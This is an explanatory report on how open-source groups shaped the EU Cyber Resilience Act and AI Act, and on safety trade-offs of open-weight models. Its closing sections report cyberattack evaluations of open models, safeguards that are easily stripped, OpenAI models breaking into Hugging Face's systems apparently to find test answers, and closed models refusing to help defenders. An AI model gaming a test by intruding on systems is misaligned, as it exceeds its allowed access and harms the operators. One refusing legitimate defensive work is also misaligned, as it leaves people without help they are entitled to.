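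The stewards' exemption from fines contained a mistake when the law was published. Article 64(10) lifted only the fines in paragraphs 3 to 9 of that article, but the fines for failing to report an exploited vulnerability are in paragraph 2, which has the highest maximum. Under a literal reading, a steward that missed a report could have been fined up to 15 million euros. The exemption had therefore omitted the fine that mattered most to stewards, since paragraph 3 does not mention their own duties in Article 24. The Council of the European Union's *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments* (2025) corrects this by changing a 3 to a 2 in every language, under a procedure for obvious errors. A drafting slip seems the most likely explanation, since point (b) already referred to "any infringement".

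### How much of this was the campaign's doing?

The final negotiations took place behind closed doors, so the evidence consists of timing, wording and what people said afterwards.

The timing suggests that the campaign had an effect. Open-source groups condemned Parliament's text in July and mostly welcomed the deal in December. Aertsen added a note to his 2022 article saying that his concerns "have been heard". ITPro's *Reprieve for open source industry as agreement reached on Cyber Resilience Act* quoted Parliament's lead negotiator, Nicola Danti, as saying after the deal that he and his colleagues had "addressed the concerns of the open source community". Politicians often say such things after a deal, and Danti did not name an amendment or an organisation. But he did not need to mention the open-source community, and it was one of only a few groups he singled out.

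The Act's wording is better evidence of the campaign's influence. Recital 18 refers to "a clear distinction between the development and supply phases", which is close to what the Open Source Initiative and Carrez had wanted. The sentence on regular releases settles a doubt that probably only someone familiar with open-source projects would raise. The Commission's duty under Article 9 to consult the open-source community resembles the permanent dialogue that the April signatories requested.

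The Open Source Initiative went further and declared its January recommendation "accepted and implemented". This is true of CE markings, which remain the responsibility of those who sell products. The claim is otherwise overstated, because the Initiative had wanted the Act to exclude all activity before commercial deployment, and stewards now have duties during development.

*The CRA and the Challenges of Regulating Cybersecurity in Open Environments*, Lucas Lasota's case study of how open-source groups intervened in the legislation, is the fullest academic account. Lasota concluded that their joint effort "galvanised broad changes in the text". He noted that the proposal mentioned open source only in recital 10, whereas the term appears 57 times in the final law, across 10 recitals and 13 articles. The increase is evidence that legislators paid attention to the subject, but not of who made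 them do so, and some of the mentions impose duties. Lasota also relied largely on the campaigners' own publications for his account of the negotiations, so his study is not fully independent confirmation of their story. Ruohonen and Timmers were more cautious, noting that the proposal had been stricter on open source and writing that lobbying was "perhaps" successful.

Large industry associations also pushed for changes. On 11 July 2023, eight days before the committee vote, the Software Alliance, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, the Developers Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council published a joint letter with their own list of fixes. Companies and some member states also worried that reports of unfixed vulnerabilities would spread too widely across Europe. According to Ruohonen and Timmers, the negotiators resolved that dispute by letting national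 response teams delay passing reports on in exceptional cases. The member states' July position gave companies 24 months to prepare, and the final law gave them 36. The extra year benefited every manufacturer, so the open-source campaign was probably not the main reason for it.

Van Gulik thanked "the industry players" and wrote that many industrial groups that use open source had also joined the talks with policymakers, which makes it hard to separate industry's efforts from the foundations'. But a company that builds products from free components had at least one reason to prefer the draft. If volunteers had been responsible for certifying their libraries, the company would only have had to check for a CE marking. Under the final law, it has to examine those libraries itself. Lobbying by manufacturers alone would probably not have produced that result, though many of them may also have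 feared losing the free code.

The Commission's attitude helped the campaign. Its officials said at FOSDEM in February 2023, two months before the April letter, that they wanted the law to affect open source as little as possible. Recital 10 had already suggested this. Campaigners therefore had to show officials who shared their aim that the text would not achieve it. This was much easier than converting opponents, and may be part of what Aertsen meant by luck.

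Unlike the exemptions, the steward category seems to have come from the legislators. Van Gulik said "the policy makers introduced" it after long explanations of how open source works. It addressed a problem they faced, because simply exempting foundations would have left nobody with a legal duty towards some of the world's most widely used software. The campaign very probably secured the detailed protections for contributors, hosts and non-profits, at least in their final form. It prompted the steward category but did not design it, and other groups can claim as much credit for the longer timetable and the softer reporting rules.

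### Debian's objection

Not everyone celebrated. Debian is a volunteer project that assembles thousands of open-source programs into a free operating system, and its developers can vote on public statements. Debian's *General Resolution* (2023) records a choice between three texts on the Cyber Resilience Act and the new rules on liability for defective products:

- The first accepted that many of the rules seemed reasonable but warned of grave problems for free software, and asked for an exemption for small businesses or, at the very least, for people who work alone.
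- The second welcomed the law, blamed irresponsible vendors for the state of computer security, and asked legislators to make it clear beyond doubt that open-source developers were not commercial vendors.
- The third demanded a complete exemption for open source.

The first text beat the second by 72 votes to 67 and the third by 71 to 58. At least 156 of Debian's 1,004 developers took part. Norwood (2023) published the result as Debian's position in *Statement about the EU Cyber Resilience Act*. A shift of three votes would have put the second text ahead, so the published statement would mislead readers about how united the volunteers were.

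The statement also came too late, as voting ran from 9 to 22 December, after the negotiators had reached their deal. The text still described the negotiations as under way. Hubert thought it reflected an earlier version of the law, and several of its complaints no longer applied. For example, Debian doesn't have to find out which of its components are commercial, and people can pass on its software without becoming distributors. The statement also suggested that developers would have 24 hours to report every security issue they discovered. The rival second text correctly limited this to vulnerabilities that attackers were already exploiting.

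The final law did not resolve one objection from Debian's developers, who feared that many small firms, and most probably all self-employed developers, would be unable to meet its requirements and would go out of business. Debian depends on these people's work. The law has no general exemption for them. A one-person business that sells its own open-source program is a manufacturer, with largely the same duties as a large company. It can assess the product itself, and Article 64 spares small firms a fine if they miss the 24-hour deadline for a first report, but they must still do the assessment and file the report.

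The Open Source Initiative wrote that "digital artisans" who use open source on a small scale would need guidance from the Commission, and that the meaning of "making available on the market" needed careful clarification. All the experts it had met said that using a system like Debian in a business was unlikely to require a CE marking for the system itself.

Debian predicted closures but gave no figures to support this. Its underlying point is still fair, because the Act created a special regime for foundations with staff but not for developers who sell software on their own. However, nearly all European software businesses are very small, so if all small sellers had been exempt, their customers would have lost most of the law's protection.

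### Whether the groups exaggerated

In 2023, campaigners made dramatic predictions about how the law would affect open source in Europe. ITPro reported that advocates called it a "death knell" for open-source development there. Brock mentioned talk of providers blocking their code from the EU, and Brockmeier saw a "strong possibility" that developers would avoid working there. The Linux Foundation and others warned that people might no longer be able to distribute open-source software in the EU.

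Ruohonen and Timmers suspected that this last argument might have been part of "an aggressive lobbying strategy". They cited Hubert's article, which used the phrase "regulatory anger" and judged the new duties modest and fairly easy to meet. But Hubert was assessing the final compromise, after the legislators had rewritten the parts that worried people most. He did not dismiss the earlier worries, and wrote that if all the law's rules applied to open source, "the consequences would be terrible". The light duties in the final law are therefore weak evidence about whether the draft was dangerous.

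The warnings about a blockade rested on talk and on guesses about how developers abroad would react, and none of these critics named a project that had decided to leave. The complaint that the draft left volunteers unsure of their legal position had much better support. Campaigners who combined the two arguments gave officials a reason to discount both.

Ruohonen and Timmers also thought that many open-source lobbyists had overlooked two useful parts of the law. Article 25 covers voluntary security attestation, and Article 13(6) requires a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component to report it to whoever maintains the component. This may be true of the louder critics, but Aertsen and Hubert both explained Article 13(6) to developers soon after the deal, and Hubert also covered attestation.

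### What the new division of duties does for security

Open-source groups had argued throughout that businesses profiting from the code should be responsible for its flaws. In principle this makes sense, because a manufacturer knows how it uses a component, has customers to protect and can spread the cost over its sales. The volunteer who wrote the component may not know that the product exists.

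Hubert illustrated the effect with libwebp, an image library maintained by Google. A serious flaw in it had recently forced a rushed security update worldwide. The law does not cover libwebp directly because Google does not monetise it, but it does cover Google's browser, Chrome, which relies on the library. Google therefore has to take care of libwebp anyway. Hubert expected most open-source software to get similar indirect scrutiny, paid for by the companies that use it.

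The legislators also required manufacturers that write a fix for a vulnerable component to share the code with the component's maintainer (Article 13(6)). Under the draft, manufacturers could have kept such fixes to themselves. Aertsen likened the new duty to copyleft, a type of open-source licence that requires people who distribute a modified program to share their changes. Sharing fixes also helps the component's other users, so the duty clearly benefits the public as well as volunteers.

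The sharpest criticism is that the law does not pay for open-source maintenance. *the cra is not about open source* (2026) points out that it creates no fund and does not oblige manufacturers to support the projects they depend on. A company must exercise "due diligence" over its components, but it can do that by scanning them for known flaws, replacing a risky one or buying a supported version from a firm such as Red Hat. The essay compares this to making a haulage firm responsible for every bridge on its route, which would lead the firm to look for a route with fewer bridges before repairing any.

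The steward category does little to change this. According to the essay, a foundation that becomes a steward takes on duties without gaining anything that manufacturers have to buy. Attestation might eventually be something to sell, because recital 21 allows manufacturers, users and public authorities to pay for it, but Article 25 only lets the Commission set up attestation programmes and doesn't require it to. Manufacturers must also list the components in their products, but they can keep the list confidential, so a maintainer can't rely on it to find out how many products contain their library.

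The essay slightly overstates its case when it describes the duty to report vulnerabilities as the closest the law comes to helping the original project. It leaves out the duty to share fixes and recital 22, which lets national authorities collect manufacturers' component lists and work out together which open-source software Europe depends on most. Governments could use the results to decide what to fund, although nothing obliges them to. The essay is right on its main point, that an exemption removes a burden from maintainers but does not give them time or money to fix anything.

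The Act also leaves a gap for people who install free software directly. If a volunteer publishes a password manager and nobody sells it, the user has no manufacturer to hold responsible, and often no steward either. The draft might have covered some of these programs, but it is doubtful that this would have made them safer, since a volunteer facing a risk assessment and a possible fine could have stopped publishing updates.

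Ruohonen and Timmers had "a small doubt" about whether authorities could deter stewards, such as foundations, from ignoring their duties without the threat of a fine. Authorities can still order corrective action, and a foundation's reputation depends on good security, so the risk is probably small for well-known organisations. It is greater for a company that qualifies as a steward and cares less about what other developers think of it.

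The final law is very likely better for security than the draft, because it puts the work on organisations that can do it and requires them to pass on their fixes. But it does not fund maintenance, so it leaves the original problem mostly unsolved. Manufacturers' main duties do not apply until December 2027, so nobody can yet measure the law's effect on vulnerabilities. The Commission has until 11 December 2030 to publish its first evaluation.

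## What did open-source groups ask for and get in the AI Act?

The open-source groups that lobbied on the AI Act got a partial exemption. Developers who publish a general-purpose AI model under an open licence are exempt from some documentation requirements, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Much of this resembles what the groups had asked for, but several governments and companies also lobbied for lighter rules on models, so it is harder to tell whose efforts mattered than it is with the Cyber Resilience Act.

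### From no mention to a disputed exemption

The Commission's April 2021 proposal did not mention open source, as Muñoz Ferrandis (2023) noted in *Deciphering Open Source in the EU AI Act*. Muñoz Ferrandis worked at Hugging Face, which runs a popular website for sharing AI models. The omission hardly mattered at first, because the proposal regulated AI systems by their use. Someone who published a model had no duties unless the model became part of a high-risk system.

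The member states changed this in their position of 6 December 2022 (timeline at europeansources.info). They added rules for "general purpose AI systems", explicitly including open-source ones, and applied many of the high-risk requirements to them.

By contrast, the Parliament negotiators' draft of 23 March 2023 exempted open-source "AI components", meaning software, models and data. The exemption did not cover components that a provider supplied as part of a high-risk system, a banned system or a system with transparency duties, such as a chatbot. Putting a component in a public repository would not count as placing it on the market. However, the draft denied the exemption to general-purpose models, which were to have their own requirements in a new Article 28b.

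The draft listed almost the same signs of commercial activity as recital 10 of the proposed Cyber Resilience Act, which open-source groups were trying to change at the same time.

### The letter and the paper

Eight organisations objected to that last sentence in April 2023. Their letter, Open Future's *AI Act open source exemption*, went to four members of Parliament working on the law. Open Future is a European think tank on digital commons. The other signatories were GitHub, Hugging Face, OpenForum Europe, Wikimedia, the licensing non-profit Creative Commons, and the non-profit research groups EleutherAI, which builds open language models, and LAION, which publishes large datasets for training image models.

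They asked Parliament to strike the sentence but called much of the rest of the exemption "well-reasoned", including that it left commercially deployed and high-risk open-source systems within the law. Their most concrete argument was about a research project in which EleutherAI had published 16 models, each with 154 snapshots from different points in training. If every snapshot counted as a model, EleutherAI would have had to make nearly 2,500 entries in an EU database.

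Parliament kept the sentence in the position it adopted on 14 June 2023, which changed the term to "foundation models" but still gave them no exemption. The groups liked Parliament's recitals on public repositories, but these were already in the March draft, so the letter cannot have led to them, though earlier lobbying may have. GitHub recounts in *How to get AI regulation right for open source* that it had followed the law since 2021 and had recommended a "tailored exemption" to Parliament. This is GitHub's own account, and it does not identify any wording that came from the company.

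With the final negotiations under way, six of the eight organisations (all but OpenForum Europe and Wikimedia) published a longer paper in July. EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* contains five requests:

1. Define "AI components" clearly.
2. Make clear that developing open-source components together, and sharing them in public repositories, does not bring developers under the Act.
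3. Create an AI Office, as Parliament had proposed, that works with the open-source community.
4. Allow limited testing in real-world conditions under the exemption for research.
5. Set requirements for foundation models in proportion to their use and the way people develop them.

Most of the detail was about the last request. Article 28b would have required every provider to set up a quality management system, which normally depends on having a finished product and staff who know the law. Providers would also have had to measure the resources they used in training, but volunteer projects often train on other people's computers. They would have had to keep documentation available for ten years, and a loose group of volunteers may have nobody to do that. EleutherAI itself had operated for nearly three years before it became a legal entity.

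The six organisations proposed two tiers of duties for foundation models. All models put into service or made available on the market would need documentation, data governance and a risk assessment. Heavier duties would apply only to models in commercial use or above a threshold that the AI Office would set and review.

They did not claim that openness made regulation unnecessary. Creative Commons rejected a full exemption in its post *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, which has the same title as the paper, and acknowledged that open-source AI can make harmful uses accessible to more people.

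### What the final law exempts

The negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023, and the Act became law the following summer. Four of its provisions concern open source.

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act, unless they are high-risk, involve banned practices or have transparency duties. *The EU AI Act* (2024), by the law firm Orrick, calls this exemption "surprisingly limited". The Act would impose hardly any duties on the exempt systems anyway, so the developer of an open-source spam filter, for example, gains very little.

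Under Article 25(4), a company that builds a high-risk system must have a written agreement with its suppliers covering the information and technical help it needs from them. People who publish free tools or components do not have to sign one, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Recital 89* page shows that the legislators still wanted these developers to publish model cards, which are short descriptions of a model and its limits. As in the Cyber Resilience Act, the company that sells the product does the compliance work.

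Articles 53(2) and 54(6) matter most for general-purpose models. They free providers of open models from three duties:

- keeping technical documentation about training, testing and evaluation, which authorities can request
- preparing information for companies that want to build the model into their own systems
- appointing an authorised representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere

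Two duties remain, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page. Every provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including by respecting rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining. Providers must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template. Legislators kept these duties because an open release does not necessarily reveal what the developer trained the model on.

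To qualify, a provider must publish the model's parameters and information on its architecture and use, but can keep the training data and code private. In their July paper, the six organisations had described openness in AI as including the code and "meaningful transparency about the training data", so a model can count as open under the Act without meeting their description. The consultancy inno3 also thought, in *Open Source and AI*, that the Act's wording showed a narrow interpretation of open source.

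The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk because the legislators justified it on grounds of transparency. In recital 102, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 102*, they reasoned that a model is already highly transparent if its parameters and basic information are public, so requiring separate documentation would add less. But publishing a model's parameters does not establish whether it could help someone carry out a serious attack, and it does nothing to prevent one. The European Commission's *Recital 104* page states that openness is not a sufficient reason to excuse a model with systemic risk from the Act. Its provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

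### How the requests fared

| Request | Result | In the final law |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the sentence that denied general-purpose models the exemption (April) | Partly met | Open models escape three duties, but not if they carry systemic risk |
| Define "AI components" | Partly met | Recital 103 describes them, but the Act's list of definitions does not |
| Keep open development and public repositories outside the Act | Partly met | Suppliers of free components are exempt from Article 25(4). Publishing a general-purpose model in a repository can still bring duties |
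| Create an AI Office that works with open source | Partly met | The Office exists, as part of the Commission, but has no specific duty to consult open-source groups |
| Allow limited real-world testing for research | Partly met | Systems built solely for research are exempt, but the general exemption for development excludes real-world testing |
| Set proportionate rules for foundation models | Met | There are two tiers, with a threshold that the Commission can adjust |

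Negotiators weakened the request about repositories the most in the final talks. Parliament had written that sharing components in an open repository should not count as placing them on the market. According to the European Commission's *Recital 103* page, the final text provides only that sharing them there is not "in itself" a form of monetisation. This protects the developer's exemption but does not settle whether the Act applies at all.

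The final rules are lighter in one respect than the six organisations had proposed. The organisations had accepted risk assessment and technical documentation for all foundation models on the market. The Act requires risk assessment only for models with systemic risk, and it also exempts open models without systemic risk from the documentation. It is more lenient than the proposal mainly for open models that companies supply commercially, because the coalition had also wanted non-commercial sharing to remain outside the Act.

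### Mistral, France and the other opponents of model rules

Open source was controversial up to the final negotiations, according to Orrick's *The EU AI Act Open Source Exceptions and Considerations* (2024). Some argued that the law would stifle innovation if it had no exemptions, while others argued that unrestricted release of models could create security problems. The negotiators were also arguing about whether to regulate general-purpose models at all.

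In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against binding rules for the models themselves. The three governments wanted developers to publish model cards and follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties.

Mistral, a Paris company founded that April, took a similar view. It had released its first model in September under a standard open-source licence, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the law should regulate applications rather than the underlying models. Mistral was also closely connected to French politics through Cédric O, an adviser and shareholder who had been France's junior minister for digital affairs until 2022. The German company Aleph Alpha also opposed strict rules for models.

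The three governments lost on their main demand, because the Act contains binding duties for general-purpose models, enforced with fines. President Emmanuel Macron criticised the deal within days, which suggests that France had wanted more. But the governments probably helped to make the duties lighter. Providers of ordinary models, open or closed, no longer have to assess risks or set up a quality management system. The coalition had accepted risk assessment and had asked for relief from the quality management duty mainly for non-commercial developers. Pressure from governments and companies therefore explains this general relief better than the July paper does. The companies can also use a code of practice to show compliance, a weaker version of the codes of conduct in the joint paper.

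The open-source exemption for models could have come from the coalition or from national governments. The coalition had asked for it since April, and the two tiers with an adjustable threshold look much like its July proposal. But Spain, which was chairing the Council's meetings, was also working on a tiered approach by October, and an exemption for open models suited Mistral and the French government.

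Nobody has shown that Mistral by itself changed a particular provision. Its position matched the French government's, and Cédric O knew the ministers, but a government that wanted a national AI champion may not have needed much persuading. The exemption also helped Mistral less than its lobbying might suggest, because the company released its most capable model, Mistral Large, in February 2024 without publishing the parameters, so that model could not qualify.

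### What counts as open and free of charge

The phrase "free and open-source licence" and the idea of monetisation are both too imprecise for a developer to apply with confidence. The European Commission explains how it interprets them in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), on which it bases its enforcement.

A licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The provider may require credit, and may require people to pass on modified versions under the same or comparable terms. The Commission gives four examples of conditions that disqualify a licence:

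- allowing only non-commercial or research use
- forbidding redistribution
- requiring an additional licence above a certain number of users
- requiring a separate commercial licence for specific uses

The guidelines are less consistent about restrictions meant to prevent harm. One paragraph allows no limits on use except those about credit and redistribution terms. A later one lets providers prohibit uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and does not unfairly target anyone. The later paragraph probably prevails because it is more specific. This matters for models such as BLOOM, which came from a research collaboration of over 1,200 people that the July paper praised. BLOOM's "responsible AI" licence forbids certain harmful uses. Many open-source developers would not call it open source, because they expect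 an open-source licence to permit any use.

The model must also be free of charge in a broad sense:

| The exemption is lost if | The exemption survives if |
|---|---|
| Academic use is free but commercial use costs money | The provider sells optional services that do not affect free use |
| Users must buy support or training to get access | Support is available for a fee but nobody has to buy it |
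| The only place to get the model is the provider's own site, which charges for access or shows paid advertisements | The provider also sells a premium version with extra features |
| Users must hand over personal data, except strictly for the model's security | The transaction is between two microenterprises, the smallest class of business |

The rules on paid support closely affect open-source developers. In the Cyber Resilience Act, campaigners persuaded legislators to accept support sold at cost. The AI Act's legislators kept the older wording, and recital 103 still lists technical support as a way of monetising a component. The Commission then softened this considerably by letting companies profit from support that customers are free to refuse.

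The rule against monetisation also has a weak legal basis. Articles 53(2) and 54(6) set conditions on the licence and publication, but none on money. That rule comes only from recital 103, which is not binding. A company that lost the exemption because of advertisements on its download page could argue that its licence met every condition in the articles. The Commission would probably reply that the recital explains what "free" means, and only the Court of Justice can settle the matter.

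### The law since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) reported. The Commission can now demand information, test models itself, order a recall and impose fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

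The EU amended the Act a few days before enforcement began. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) leaves Articles 2(12), 53(2) and 54(6) unchanged, so the exemption for general-purpose models is the same as in 2024. Two changes do affect open-source developers.

The first is in Article 25(4), on suppliers to high-risk systems. The legislators added "AI model" to the list of things that require a written agreement, and made breaches punishable by a fine. They kept the exemption for free tools and components but did not add "AI model" to it. The exemption probably covers small, specialised models anyway, although a literal reading suggests that people who publish them must now sign agreements. It applies to components "other than general-purpose AI models", and that exclusion makes sense only if models count as components. There is time to clarify this, because Article 25 and the other high-risk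 rules do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

The second change is a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It took effect on 2 December 2026. Open-source systems have no exemption from the Act's bans, so a developer who releases an image generator needs reasonable safeguards if such output is foreseeable and easy to reproduce. The legislators recognised that a developer can't correct copies others have already downloaded. If someone gets around the safeguards, how the developer released the system is relevant under recital 12 of the amending law, which lists open-source release as an example.

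### A volunteer group's small free model

Suppose volunteers train a language model with 3 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, or word fragments, and publish it under a standard open-source licence. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, so this model would take about 1.8 × 10^22 operations.

The Commission normally treats a language model as general-purpose only if training it took more than 10^23 operations. The volunteers are well below that, so they have no duties as model providers and do not need the exemption in Article 53(2). The Commission proposed a lower threshold during its consultation, but raised it because the smaller models it had used as examples came from academic groups and research non-profits, which it did not consider representative of what the Act should cover. This change may help small volunteer projects more than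 the exemption does.

EleutherAI's worry about 2,500 database entries also no longer applies. The final Act does not require providers to register general-purpose models in that database, and the Commission treats different stages of a model's development as a single model. The largest of the 16 models has 12 billion parameters, and training it on about 300 billion tokens took roughly 2 × 10^22 operations.

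If the volunteers then train a model with 7 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens, they use about 1.3 × 10^23 operations and probably have a general-purpose model. The exemption now frees them from writing technical documentation, preparing information for other companies and, if they live outside the EU, appointing a representative. They still need a copyright policy and a training-data summary. The website that hosts the model is not its provider. The Commission would usually hold the group's coordinator responsible, and that person may not expect it.

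Even these two duties may not apply, because the Act covers only models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity". The Commission lists uploading a model to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market, but says each case needs its own assessment. The AI Act lacks the Cyber Resilience Act's detailed recitals on donations and non-profits, so the volunteers face much the same uncertainty as the compression library's developers did in 2022, and would be wise to write the summary anyway.

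If they also use the model to run a public chatbot, they are supplying an AI system. Article 2(12) does not exempt them from the transparency rules, so they have to make sure users know they are talking to a machine.

### A company's model with a restricted licence

A company trains a model with 10^24 operations and lets anyone download it. Most people can use it freely, but businesses with more than 700 million monthly users need the company's permission. Meta has used a clause like this in its licences for the Llama models.

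This model is open-weight but does not qualify for the exemption, because the Commission names such user limits as disqualifying. This applies even though the clause affects only a handful of the world's largest companies. The model's provider therefore has all the ordinary duties: technical documentation, information for businesses that build on the model, a copyright policy, a training-data summary and, if it is based outside the EU, an authorised representative.

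The company could qualify for the exemption by removing the clause. It could still sell optional support or a premium version, and could probably forbid uses that seriously endanger public safety. It would lose the exemption if it offered the model only on its own site and charged for access. Avoiding the documentation duty may not benefit the company much, since its own engineers would need records of training and testing anyway, so it may well prefer to keep the clause and produce the documentation.

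### A freely licensed model above 10^25 operations

Another developer plans to train a model using 2 × 10^25 operations and publish it under a licence with no restrictions. The law presumes that the model carries systemic risk, so the exemption does not apply. The developer has all the duties of an ordinary provider, plus those on evaluation, risk reduction, incidents and cybersecurity. The same rules apply whether the developer is a company, a university or a non-profit.

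The duties begin before release. Developers have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. Because they plan their computing in advance, they will often have to do this before the main training run starts.

The developer can try to persuade the Commission that the model carries no systemic risk, but has to supply the evidence and comply with the duties in the meantime. Safeguards do not count as evidence, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to reduce. Showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced models is more promising. The Commission does not treat their level of capability as fixed, so the argument should become easier for a model just above the 10^25 threshold as the leading models improve. If the Commission agrees, the model leaves the systemic-risk class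 and the ordinary open-source exemption applies again. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, even if the model has an open licence.

People who adapt the published model mostly have no such duties. The Commission regards them as providers of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's capabilities or risks. As a guide, it uses a threshold of more than a third of the original computation, which here would be nearly 7 × 10^24 operations, more than almost any volunteer could afford.

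## Does the AI Act's open-source exemption help or harm safety?

The AI Act lets developers publish a model's weights (its trained parameters) with or without the exemption. The exemption only changes the paperwork for openly licensed models without systemic risk, so its direct effect on safety, good or bad, is probably small. The systemic-risk limit matters more, because the developer of a dangerous open model below it also doesn't have to test for severe risks or reduce them.

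### What outsiders can check

In 2023 open-source groups argued that AI is safer when outsiders can inspect it. According to LAION's *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*, sent that April, open data, models and workflows let researchers and authorities audit a system, find its risks and prepare countermeasures. The paper that EleutherAI and five other organisations published in July gives the example of Lensa, a photo app that had produced sexualised images of women. Lensa relied on Stable Diffusion, an openly available image model trained on a public LAION dataset, so a reporter could search the dataset and find pictures that encouraged such output.

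The reporter needed the training data, though, and a developer can keep its data private and still qualify for the exemption. The July paper itself explains that source code is usually enough to understand what ordinary software does, but understanding an AI system also requires knowing how its developers trained it. Published weights therefore reveal less than published source code, and the open-source community's experience with code does not automatically apply to AI.

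Weights are still useful to researchers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) needs them for some of its safety research, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). EleutherAI trained its 16 research models on the same data in the same order so that researchers could study, for example, how bias in the data affects a model's output. But these benefits come from publication, and most such developers would presumably publish without the exemption.

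### Who needs relief from the costs

A small developer may want to comply but be unable to. Parliament wanted energy figures, but EleutherAI wrote in 2023 that its cloud providers treated some of them as proprietary. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers who publish code and models alongside their papers, as is normal in the field, may be liable under the Act despite its commitment not to interfere with science. Research groups often can't deal with such problems the way a company with a legal department can.

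Many open developers are small. By the July paper's count, individuals owned nine of the 20 most popular generative AI projects on GitHub, academic groups and startups owned another nine, and large technology companies owned only two. But developers normally have no duties to be exempted from if they train a model with fewer than 10^23 operations, and few small groups can afford much more computing than that. The best open-weight models above that threshold come from companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and OpenAI, which can pay someone to write documentation. An exemption based on the developer's size would fit the argument about costs better than one based on the licence.

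The most useful part of the exemption for the Chinese companies may be that they need no EU representative. If one of their exempt models causes concern, the Commission may have no documentation to request and nobody in the EU to ask.

### Competition

Supporters of open models also argue that these models stop a few companies from controlling AI. Since 2023, the number of open-weight models and the number of developers making them have grown faster than those for closed models, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025). In one marketplace, the balance between open and closed models shifted with their relative prices and abilities, which suggests that they compete. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites one developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted coding costs about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents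 with DeepSeek.

Cheap access to models does not give more people the ability to train them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open models may undermine safety, but acknowledges that the computing infrastructure for advanced training is still becoming more concentrated. Competition can also harm safety. In July 2026, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. Willison (2026) explained in *Open letters about AI development* that they were worried about intense competitive pressure. The exemption saves a company far less than a large training run costs, so it probably has little effect on who competes.

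### After the weights are out

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, block users, fix faults and withdraw the model. Publishing the weights permanently ends this control, as AISI points out. People can then run unmonitored private copies, and can often easily remove the safeguards the developer trained into the model.

Websites that host models can take a dangerous one down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers this a significant barrier to casual misuse, though removal does not affect existing copies. Companies that build on an open model inherit its flaws, and its developer can't make them install a corrected version. The exemption makes this problem slightly worse, because the developer doesn't have to prepare any information for those companies beyond what it must publish anyway.

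The damage a published model could do depends on its abilities, and the best recent evidence concerns cyberattacks. AISI gave models 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network, in 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as a closed model released almost seven months before it. Overall, AISI estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

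Price also matters, because an attacker who can afford many attempts can use a less capable model. One run on the network cost about $85 with the closed model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which made less progress.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 soon overtook GLM-5.2. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it on the same network for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so this shows a threat to small, poorly protected organisations more than to a bank. A second test used 41 vulnerabilities in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never gained full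 control of the target, while the best models did so in 20 cases on average.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, which remain on for the public. The gap between open and closed models may therefore be smaller for someone with bad intentions than it was in the tests.

Other measurements give a similar lag but no steady trend. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the leading models by an average of four months on its general index since January 2026. Its list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and a lag of 6 to 7 months on cyber abilities in October 2026. AISI and Epoch used different tests, so AISI's July figure and Epoch's October figure do not show that the gap has widened again. Open models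 seem to trail the leading models by roughly half a year or less.

That gap is not very reassuring if the leading models are improving quickly. Epoch also reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. This is a particular problem for open-source projects because they usually prepare their fixes in public.

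### Do open models help defenders?

Defenders can use open models too. In July 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's production systems, apparently to find the test's answers. Leading American closed models refused to process the evidence because they could not tell a defender from an attacker, according to ComplexDiscovery, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open model to help contain the attack.

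Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that systems that stop one attack could stop millions more. Papadatos, of the AI safety organisation SaferAI, called this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, arguing that ransomware criminals can change tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can. The incident is good evidence that open models can help in an emergency, but closed-model companies could meet much of the same need by refusing fewer requests from verified defenders.

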